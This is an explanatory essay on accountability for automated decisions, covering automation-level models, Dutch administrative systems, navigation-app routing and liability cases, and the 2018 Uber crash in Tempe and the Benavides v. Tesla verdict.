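# From retrieving information to making decisions: accountability for automated systems in transport, criminal justice and weapons

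## What separates retrieving information from making a decision?

In an automated decision, a computer's output determines an outcome for someone, either automatically or unless a person steps in. Information retrieval is an older use of computers, in which the computer finds and shows stored facts, and a person judges what they mean and what to do about them. Decision support lies between the two, because a system ranks, scores or recommends, but a person formally makes the choice.

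Governments, companies and armed forces use all three, sometimes within one piece of software, to route drivers, steer cars, restrict access to parole, pick people for investigation and propose military targets. Some of these systems use modern machine learning, and others use a table of points that a clerk could add up by hand. Both kinds raise much the same problem of accountability. When an outcome turns out to be wrong, someone ought to explain it, but everyone involved can point to a step that another person or the machine performed.

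### Stages and levels

The usual vocabulary for this distinction comes from human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with machines. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can do into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. A smoke detector automates acquisition and analysis and leaves the people in the building to choose what to do. A sprinkler that opens at a set temperature is hardly more intelligent, but it automates all four stages.

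The idea of degrees is older. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles that did part of their work under a person's supervision, and their ladder of automation levels spread from there to other fields. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter in the 2003 design standard of the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a version with ten rungs. From least to most automated, they are:

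1. The computer gives no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It cuts the list to a few.
4. It suggests one option.
5. It acts if a person approves.
6. It acts unless a person vetoes the action within a set time.
7. It acts, then reports.
8. It acts, and reports only on request.
9. It acts, and reports only if its own program calls for a report.
10. It acts with no human involvement.

The step from requiring a person's approval to allowing only a veto matters most for accountability, because the system then acts even if the person does nothing. For tasks with high uncertainty and risk, the FAA chapter advises designers to stay below both levels and have the automation do no more than suggest a preferred option.

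### One record, from display to outcome

In an invented example, a city housing office pays a monthly allowance to 10,000 households, including that of a tenant called Anna Lund. At the first stage, the computer only acquires information. A clerk types in her name, and the screen shows her address, her declared income and the date of her last review.

The office then installs a routine that sorts files by the gap between declared income and tax records, and Lund's file moves from the middle of an alphabetical list to 480th place. A supplier later adds a risk score, which uses recorded facts about a person or case to estimate how likely an event is, in this case an overpayment. Lund's file scores 71 out of 100. Sorting and scoring are both forms of analysis, and clerks can doubt the score or ignore it.

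Next, a manager sends a memo telling clerks to suspend payment on every file scoring 70 or more until the tenant proves the income figure. The memo makes 70 a threshold, a score at which a different treatment begins. The formula and the screen haven't changed. On Monday, Lund's score of 71 was only a remark about her file, but on Tuesday a clerk suspends her rent money because of it. If the manager had written 75, Lund would have noticed nothing. Finally, the office connects the score to the payment system, which suspends allowances overnight and prints the letters. This last step might take only one comparison and one instruction in code.

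Banks made a similar change. The Brookings Institution's *Why AI is just automation* describes how a credit score and a cutoff replaced a banker's judgement about who should get a loan. Authority passed from the banker who met the customer to an underwriting department that sees only the file. The banker could once lend to a promising applicant who failed the formal criteria, but a strict cutoff doesn't allow this. Applicants as a group may not have lost by the change, since bankers often used their discretion to favour the well connected, as the same report points out.

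### What happens if nobody acts?

A practical way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens to the affected person if nobody acts after the output appears. Lund's allowance still arrives if the computer only displays, sorts or scores her file, but it stops if the office has connected the score to the payment system. An outsider can often find the answer in a procedure manual without understanding the formula.

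Dutch student grants went through most of this sequence in real life. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials originally had very wide latitude to judge each applicant's talent and need. They might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print the officials' decisions. By the early 1980s, officials could do little but accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. After a new Student Finance Act took effect in 1986, staff typed in the forms, and the computer produced and printed the decision. A person assessed the application only if the student lodged an objection.

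The test works well for the 1986 system, where the printed decision stood if nobody acted. It works less well for the early 1980s, when an officer still had to press the button. By the test, the officer made the decision, but Bovens and Zouridis describe that responsibility as little more than a formality. The same problem arises with the clerks who received the memo about the 70-point threshold, because they must act but may not choose a different action. The test therefore needs a second condition, that the person at the keyboard has the authority, information and time to refuse. Even people who have all three show automation bias, a tendency to follow a computer's output when other evidence contradicts it or to miss what it omits.

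Inaction is also good news for someone already receiving a payment, but it can amount to a refusal for an applicant. When there isn't enough of something for everyone, even an ordered list determines who goes without for the time being. In December 2020, the Stanford hospital system had too few of the first Covid-19 vaccine doses for all its staff and used a points formula to rank them. The formula gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, as the Brookings Institution report recounts, and only five of 1,300 residents (doctors in training) made the first group. When people raised the problem, a review added two more residents, while hundreds of senior staff who were working from home kept their places.

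### Is the line only one of degree?

Stanford's list supports an objection to the whole distinction. Retrieval has always involved selection, since any search puts some files first and others on a page that nobody opens. The categories overlap even in the FAA chapter. It counts filtering and transforming data as information automation, and it recommends that such systems prioritise long lists so that the operator has fewer alternatives to consider. But it defines a decision aid as a system that narrows the alternatives to a few or suggests one, so a sorted list could fit either category.

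Software can also determine which cases reach a person. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that people submit each year. Officials handle the rest. These are tax returns that fraud-risk rules have selected, and child benefit cases that the system has flagged as possible fraud or that involve another country and lack data. An official may have complete freedom in deciding these cases without having had any say in which ones were selected.

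A separate criticism concerns the evidence behind the engineers' models. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that decades of work on the ladder have produced poor predictions of how operators perform in complex jobs. They mainly criticise the ladder, but they also doubt models of types and levels based on human information processing, including the four stages. Their argument centres on a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments, only four of which tested anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning took those four, added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator, and examined the rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance. (A value of 1 means performance always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there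 was no relation.) For the main task under routine conditions, three of the five studies gave 0, one gave −0.82 and one gave 1.

Five studies are too few to show that no relation exists, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the ladder may predict performance on simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours. But designers could not base a design on those results. Several airlines had reached a similar view from experience. Their early policies defined strict levels of cockpit automation, but they later dropped them because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that do not fit a single ladder.

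Stages and levels still work as descriptions. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence bears on forecasts, such as whether a plant operator will do better or worse with more automation. Whether Lund's money stops when nobody intervenes is a fact about the housing office, and no experiment on operators could overturn it. The point about selection is a more serious objection. It shows that "retrieval" and "decision" are poor labels for software alone, because the same sorted list is an aid when clerks can get through every file and close to a verdict when they can't. The labels fit whole arrangements, meaning the program together with the memo, the staffing and the supply of whatever people are waiting for. Plenty of arrangements will still fall in the middle, and for those it is more useful to say which stages the computer performs and what happens if nobody intervenes than to argue over the name.

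### Who has to answer?

Accountability has a loose sense, in which it means something like good conduct, and a strict one. In his 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defined the strict sense as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or an organisation, and the forum may be a superior, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

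Each element excludes something that is often mistaken for accountability. If the housing office publishes its scoring formula, it is being transparent, but no particular body has questioned it. If it consults tenants before launch, it is inviting participation, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns past conduct. The consequences don't have to be formal penalties, and the forum doesn't have to impose them itself. An ombudsman without power to punish still counts as a forum if its findings lead others to act, and career damage from bad publicity counts as a consequence. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, since without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information.

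Under this definition, a forum has to be able to find the actor. Automation makes this harder because it moves discretion, the freedom to choose how a rule applies to a case. In the student grants office, the official at the counter used to have this discretion. Bovens and Zouridis argue that it passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turn statutes into decision trees. These people never meet an applicant, but they choose which definitions to use, what a vague term will mean and which databases to link. Their choices can be legally wrong. For example, the designers of the Dutch grants system built one reading of the travel expenses scheme into the program, and the administrative court rejected that reading.

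Dutch traffic enforcement shows what citizens gained and lost in such a move. Before 1990, a police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could reduce the fine because a road sign was missing, and an unpaid fine could go before a judge. Under the system that replaced this, a camera records the number plate and a central agency's computer issues a fixed fine, regardless of the driver's manner, a missing sign or any other circumstance. Bovens and Zouridis credit the system with removing officials' personal bias but see a new kind of arbitrariness in its rigidity.

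Later research qualifies their account. Zouridis and colleagues cite studies in which front-line staff kept some discretion, though it was less visible, and note that professionals can still influence a result through the information they enter into a system. By law, a minister or senior manager must still approve whatever the engineers propose. But they also found that the child benefit and income tax systems had been added to over many years, and that even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. An agency with such systems will struggle to give the explanation that Bovens's definition requires, even if its director is willing to appear before a court.

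Four parties may have to answer for an automated outcome. The operator is the person who uses or supervises the system when it acts, such as the clerk with Lund's file on the screen. The deployer is the agency, company or armed force that puts the system into use, such as the housing office, which chose 70 as the score that triggers a suspension. The developer is the organisation that built the system and chose what the score would measure. The lawmaker wrote the rules that permit, require or forbid these actions, and may have written them with computers in mind. One body can fill two of these roles, as when an agency writes its own software.

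With so many contributors, outsiders such as a forum can't easily tell who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. The article lists four ways round it. A forum can hold the organisation liable as a single body, make its head answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens finds individual judgement the most morally adequate, but it also requires the most knowledge of how the work was divided. Courts often treat the organisation as the actor, which avoids the need for that knowledge. Some philosophers hold that automation can produce a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The Brookings Institution report is much stricter about ordinary rule-based systems, and holds the people who set the rules, or accepted them for use, responsible for what the rules do. On that view,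 the housing office cannot answer Lund by pointing to her score, because a manager decided what she would lose for scoring 71.

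## How did navigation software begin to choose for drivers?

Drivers went through much the same sequence as the clerks in the housing office, but over about 25 years and with no memo to mark the change. Each new product took over a little more of the route-finding, and most drivers were glad to stop doing it themselves.

### From a map on tape to a route that changes

The Etak Navigator, which went on sale in 1985, only displayed information. Satellite positioning (GPS) was not yet available to drivers, so the device tracked the car with wheel sensors and a compass. Honey, one of the company's founders, describes in *First-Hand: ETAK, an early vehicle navigation system* how the computer compared this track with a street map on cassette tape and corrected the car's position, assuming that cars mostly stay on roads. The destination appeared as a flashing star. According to Map Happenings' *A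 Curious Phenomenon Called ‘Etak’* (2024), the driver had to work out which roads led there. A driver stuck in a jam could look for another street on the screen, but The Christian Science Monitor's *A map you don't have to fold* noted in 1987 that that street might be just as congested.

MapQuest, a website that opened in 1996, used a computer to choose routes for drivers. A user typed in two addresses and got back a map and a list of turns. According to TechSpot, users could take the route with them by printing the map or by downloading the directions to a handheld organiser or one of the few mobile phones advanced enough to hold them. The company bought data on the typical speeds of roads and updated it a few times a year. The list didn't change once the user had it, so they could read all of it before driving and decide to skip a turn.

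In 2009 Google added spoken directions and automatic rerouting to its phone maps. *Google Maps Navigation comes to Android 2.0* (Kalai, 2009) admitted that the company's earlier written lists of directions were not much use to someone driving. The new software still did not account for current traffic when it picked a route. In March 2011 Google began to select the fastest route from live and past traffic data, a change announced in *You've got better things to do than wait in traffic* (Williams, 2011). Williams, a Google engineer, had recently driven to a museum in New York on one highway without learning that the usual one was jammed. Waze, an Israeli app that Google bought in 2013, gathered speeds and accident reports from its users' phones.

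The Etak just scrolled a map as the driver moved, but by 2011 a driver who simply followed the voice ended up on a different highway. The software is still formally decision support, because the driver can refuse any turn. But a driver usually needs to know the alternatives to have a good reason to refuse, and Williams presented not having to know them as the main attraction.

### How a program finds a route

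Routing software represents the road network as points (junctions) joined by links (stretches of road). Each link has a weight, such as the minutes it takes to drive. The program looks for the chain of links with the lowest total weight, and the quantity it adds up is called the objective.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, published the classic method for finding the shortest route in 1959. Suppose a driver can go from home to junction A in 4 minutes or to junction B in 2. B to A takes 1 minute, A to the office takes 5, and B to the office takes 8. The program works outward from the junction nearest home that it has not yet processed. It starts with B and calculates that going through B reaches A in 3 minutes, instead of the direct 4, and the office in 10. It then moves to A and calculates that going through B and then A reaches the office in 8 minutes. No other route can be faster,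 so it stops. If a jam later adds 3 minutes between A and the office, that route takes 11 minutes, and repeating the search returns the 10-minute route from B straight to the office. Live rerouting essentially repeats this search with updated travel times. Commercial services use much faster versions of it on maps with millions of links.

The same search works with kilometres or litres of fuel as weights. It can't determine which of these should matter to a driver, so the provider sets a default. For years Google's default was time. The Next Web's *Google Maps will soon suggest ‘eco-friendly routes’ by default* (2021) reported that Google said it would show the route with the lowest carbon footprint whenever the arrival time was about the same. Google's *3 new ways to navigate more sustainably with Maps* estimated that the feature could prevent more than a million tons of carbon emissions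 a year. A Google help page says the app recommends the fuel-saving route when it has "roughly the same arrival time" as the fastest one, but doesn't give a number of minutes. Few drivers will miss the minute or two, and they can switch the feature off in the settings, but Google made the default choice to accept a slightly later arrival to save fuel.

### Eighty minutes instead of sixty-five

A larger choice is whose time the program minimises. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every journey slower, even though each driver takes the fastest route available.

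In the usual textbook version, 4,000 cars travel from a start to an end by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow link that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it, followed by a wide link that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two links in the opposite order. If the cars split evenly, each narrow link carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so everyone arrives after 65 minutes.

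Now the authorities open a shortcut between the two midpoints that takes no time. A driver at the start will choose the narrow link, which takes 40 minutes even if all 4,000 cars use it, over the wide one, which takes 45. At the midpoint, the driver will choose the shortcut and the second narrow link for the same reason. Everyone therefore drives both narrow links, at 40 minutes each, and arrives after 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because that would now take 85.

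A provider that guided all 4,000 cars could aim for something else:

| Objective | Advice | Journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route for each driver, given what the others do | All 4,000 take the shortcut | 80 minutes for everyone |
| Equal times, as short as possible | 2,000 on each old route, none on the shortcut | 65 minutes for everyone |
| Lowest total time | 500 on the shortcut, 1,750 on each old route | 45 minutes for 500 drivers, 67.5 for the other 3,500 |

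Minimizing total driving time gives an average of 64.7 minutes, slightly better than the 65 minutes of an equal split, but 3,500 people drive longer so that 500 can save 20 minutes, and somebody would have to choose the 500. The equal split is also hard to maintain. If everyone else obeys, a single driver who takes the shortcut gets through in about 40 minutes, so a rival app could win customers by pointing out the shortcut.

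The drivers in Braess's example had no apps, and commuters would find such a shortcut by themselves within a few days. The numbers are also exaggerated to make the effect visible. With an app, however, the provider chooses the objective for all the drivers, and could choose a different row of the table. A driver can take or refuse a route but can't choose the objective for the other 3,999, and most never learn that there was a choice. Competition for users favours the first row.

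### The streets in between

The table omits people who live along a shortcut. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Routing Applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) examined traffic on such roads in a simulation of the Los Angeles road network. Some simulated drivers had an app and took the fastest route, while the others tended to avoid small roads. As the share with an app grew, more traffic moved onto small roads. The assumption that drivers without apps avoid these roads makes an increase almost inevitable, so the study is better evidence of how the shift works than of its size in any real neighbourhood.

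Some towns restricted through traffic without waiting for better estimates. In January 2018, Leonia, a New Jersey borough of about 9,000 people near the George Washington Bridge, closed some 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour, with fines of $200. Routing services leave out streets that are legally closed, so the ordinance also changed the apps' data. A state judge struck down the ordinance that August. Fremont, California, banned certain turns during commuting hours. In Takoma Park, Maryland, a resident reported imaginary accidents to Waze to keep cars off the street, until the company blocked the account.

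All of these change a weight or delete a link from outside. The residents could hold their council to account for closing a road, but they had no contract with the app's provider and no forum, in Bovens's sense, where they could make it explain why it valued saving a commuter two minutes above their quiet.

### When the map is wrong

*Understanding “Death by GPS”* (Lin, Kuehl and colleagues, 2017) examines serious accidents involving navigation software. No agency the researchers contacted kept records of such accidents, so they searched a news database for English-language reports from 2010 onwards. They found 158 incidents, in which 52 people died. Crashes made up 57% of the incidents, stranded or stuck cars 20%, and long detours 16%. The rest involved driving on the wrong side of the road or trespassing.

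More than half of the crashes involved only one vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of US police-reported crashes. Often a car or truck had hit a wall on a road that was too narrow, or a bridge that was too low. Where the reports gave enough detail to identify a technological cause, 53% of incidents involved a missing or incorrect fact about a road, most often its surface, its width or the height of a bridge over it. Roads missing from the map, or wrongly included on it, accounted for only 4%. Typically, the software had searched for a route correctly but used false information about a road. In one case, a Canadian couple chose the "shortest" route through rural Nevada, which included a barely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

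These percentages describe incidents reported in the news, and newspapers are more likely to cover deaths than minor damage, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many trips ended safely, so the study can't show that navigation software makes driving more dangerous overall. Of the drivers whose origin was reported, 78% were away from home and had the least local knowledge to check the instructions against. This weakens the common reaction that the driver should have looked out of the window.

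Philip Paxson had lived in Hickory, North Carolina, for two years but did not know the neighbourhood where he attended a children's birthday party on 30 September 2022. Driving home that night, he followed Google Maps onto a bridge that had collapsed in 2013, and drowned when his Jeep fell into a creek. His family sued Google for negligence in September 2023 (Schoenbaum, 2023). Their main evidence that Google had been warned is that a resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020 to report that it was sending drivers over the missing bridge. Two months later, Google confirmed that it was reviewing a report from her, but the family says it took no further action. They also argue that Google's traffic data should have shown that no car had crossed the bridge in nine years. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest showed a gap in the road where Google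 showed none.

Others besides Google could have prevented the death, and the family also sued the companies and the man they identify as responsible for the bridge and its land. Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions* reports that the highway patrol attributed the missing barriers to vandalism. North Carolina law also gives defendants an unusually strong defence, contributory negligence, which is discussed in McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father’s Death* (2023), a teaching note for business law classes. Under this rule, a victim whose own carelessness played any part in an accident generally recovers nothing. The rule does not protect a defendant who was grossly negligent or worse, which helps to explain why the family accuses Google of that. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the suit.

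In November 2024, three men on their way to a wedding in India died when their car went off an unfinished bridge over the Ramganga River in Uttar Pradesh. Firstpost reported that floods had brought down part of the bridge earlier that year and that there were no barricades or warning signs. The police acted first, opening a case against four engineers from the state's public works department and an unnamed Google Maps official, according to Deccan Herald. *Google Maps Official, PWD Engineers Booked After Car Fell Off Under-construction Bridge* (Deshmukh, 2024) gave the offence as culpable homicide not amounting to murder. Such a case starts an investigation and is not a finding of guilt. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) reported that within days Google had removed the route and the department had put up barriers. The press has not widely reported any court ruling on Google's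 part in either the American or the Indian deaths.

### Is a route a product or a piece of information?

In US law, liability depends heavily on whether a court classifies what failed as a product or as information. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product can be liable however careful it was. This rule usually doesn't apply to someone who publishes false information. Three decisions by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, show how it has distinguished the two.

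*Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a 1964 plane crash near Las Vegas that killed all 29 people aboard. The pilots used a landing chart from Jeppesen, a commercial publisher. Every figure on the chart was correct, but its two drawings of the approach, one from above and one from the side, seemed to share a scale although one covered 15 miles and the other 3. The court treated the chart as a defective product because pilots bought it to read the figures at a glance. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the Ninth Circuit went further and upheld Jeppesen's liability for a chart that accurately reproduced a flawed government procedure.

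In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two readers had relied on a reference book on mushrooms to decide what was safe to eat, and both needed liver transplants. The court refused to apply product liability law to the ideas in a book and held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. It compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. It also said that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

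A routing app resembles both an atlas and a compass. Like an atlas, it publishes facts about roads, and a Utah trial court relied on that resemblance in *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011). A pedestrian had followed Google's walking directions onto a highway with no pavement, where a car hit her. The court regarded Google as a publisher and held that it owed her no duty. But the software computes spoken directions for one trip, and the driver has a few seconds to act on each, much like a pilot with a landing chart. On the reasoning of *Jeppesen* and *Winter*, turn-by-turn guidance should be classed with the compass, and *Brocklesby* suggests that bad data from someone else would not be an excuse.

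Recent cases over other apps separate an app's design from its content. Bloomberg Government's *Google, chatbot maker to face bulk of suit over teen suicide* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Florida let most claims against the maker of a chatbot go ahead. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. In 2022, Georgia's supreme court held that Snapchat's maker could owe a duty of careful design to a man injured by a speeding user. His family blamed a feature that displayed the user's speed. The company disputed this and settled in October 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Snapchat settles lawsuit over speed filter’s alleged role in Georgia crash* (2026), so no jury will decide whether the design was at fault.

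The European Union has drawn a similar line by statute. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product but excludes pure information such as the content of an e-book. Every map contains mistakes, so under either approach the Paxson family's best argument is probably that Google gave people a way to report a missing bridge and, by the family's account, kept sending drivers over it for two years after someone reported it.

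## Who answers when a vehicle makes the driving decision?

Philip Paxson followed a route from his phone, but he steered and braked himself. In many cars, software now steers and brakes. When such a car crashes, who must answer for it depends largely on whether somebody was supposed to be supervising the software.

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts cars into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. At Level 2, the highest level of driver assistance, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes without waiting for a warning. Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Automated driving begins at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, but can require a person to take over. A Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong,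 so it can travel with no driver, as Waymo's taxis do. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere.

From Level 2 up, the car keeps driving, at least for a while, if nobody acts, so software makes the moment-to-moment decisions in a supervised Tesla as well as in a driverless taxi. Level 2 differs from Level 3 in that a person must always be ready to step in. The hardest cases so far involve cars where software was driving and a person had that duty.

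### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber was testing software it had designed to drive the car on fixed, pre-mapped routes without help. The software was still in development, so an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

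| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
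| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path. It predicted an object's movement from its type and earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the type changed. It also assumed that unknown objects stayed still and that vehicles and bicycles usually followed their lane. As a result, it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not recognise that she was crossing. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people, and the company trained them for it.

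The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had capped automatic braking at about 0.7 times the force of gravity, although the SUV could manage about 0.9 on that road. If avoiding a collision required more than the cap, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber said it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The car did not sound an alert when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid a crash within the cap, and the software was designed not to brake hard in that situation just to reduce the force of the impact. The car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

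Volvo had built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber arranged for both to switch off whenever its own software was driving, because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. The factory system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The manufacturer ran this simulation and assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's test with a dummy and a bicycle, the car also either stopped in time or slowed a great deal. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and ran both systems together.

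Vasquez was the remaining safeguard. Records showed that her account streamed a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and up about one second before. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged unusual events, but its data showed no input from her at that point. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

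Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 staff and no dedicated safety manager.

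### One prosecution

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the software. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, weak state oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement. Arizona had not required companies to apply before testing vehicles with a person on board. The city also played a small part, because a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath leading to the spot, despite signs forbidding pedestrians to cross there. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

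Prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter in March 2019, the Yavapai county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She sent the case back to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, and when.

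Prosecutors then charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, a felony with a minimum sentence of one year in prison. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). According to ABC15, a Phoenix television station, the plea deal would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, on undisclosed terms.

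The prosecutors ended up using one of Bovens's four approaches to the problem of many hands, which is to judge each individual on their own contribution. That approach requires detailed knowledge of who did what, and the prosecutors had it for Vasquez because a camera had recorded where she was looking. The one-second delay, the disconnected brakes and the empty passenger seat were decisions the company had made months earlier for stated business or engineering reasons, and it is much harder to identify when any of them became a crime. Polk may have been right about the criminal law, but without her reasons the public cannot tell whether the evidence against Uber was weak or the law did not cover that kind of decision.

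### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to people who work with automated systems. The nearest operator takes the moral and legal blame despite having had only limited control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and ran it.

One of Elish's main cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots misread what was happening and lost control. News reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had started to replace them, though not yet on that aircraft. Because of automation, the pilots also had little practice in flying by hand, and they had to take over just as the airspeed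 readings failed. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command remains directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

Elish doesn't claim that every accident follows this pattern. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and by the time the story became public, investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer after months of inquiry. Blame tends to fall on the operator when an accident is sudden and famous and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it. The Tempe crash met both conditions, and within days the city's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and left open the possibility of charges against Vasquez.

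The crumple zone concept fits Vasquez only in part. She could have prevented the death, and she was watching television at work against a rule she had learned in training, so it is hard to call the blame misplaced. But Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly, because attention drifts when a machine rarely fails, then removed her colleague and seldom checked on her. Her fault did not reduce the company's. The concept better describes what happened to Uber, which never had to defend its braking design in a criminal court, than what happened to her.

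In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) tested whether people in general blame a machine less than a human driver. Participants read short invented stories in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One driver was in charge, and the other was there to step in. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death, on scales up to 100.

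When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and whether it was a human or a machine made no reliable difference. The result changed when the main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the backup did nothing, as in Tempe. In the first experiment, with 786 participants, a machine in charge scored 68 when its backup was another machine but 57 when its backup was a human, although it behaved identically in both cases. Participants in an earlier version of the work, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), rated human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so people did not seem to be excusing the machine for incompetence.

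The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. When both drivers erred, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two experiments, but less than 4 points higher in the third, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five. The gap was 11 points in the fourth experiment and under 3 in the fifth, which was the largest, with 2,000 participants. The stories also left out the kinds of evidence that mattered in Tempe, such as a phone showing television or a disconnected brake. Awad and Levine nevertheless warn that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of such cars, and suggest that national safety rules would work better than lawsuits. Five years later, a jury had to divide the blame in a real case.

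### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

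Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not built for and had exaggerated what it could do. The jury put two thirds of the fault on McGee, so the human took the larger share, as one would expect from Awad and Levine's experiments. But it also awarded punitive damages against Tesla for the company's own conduct.

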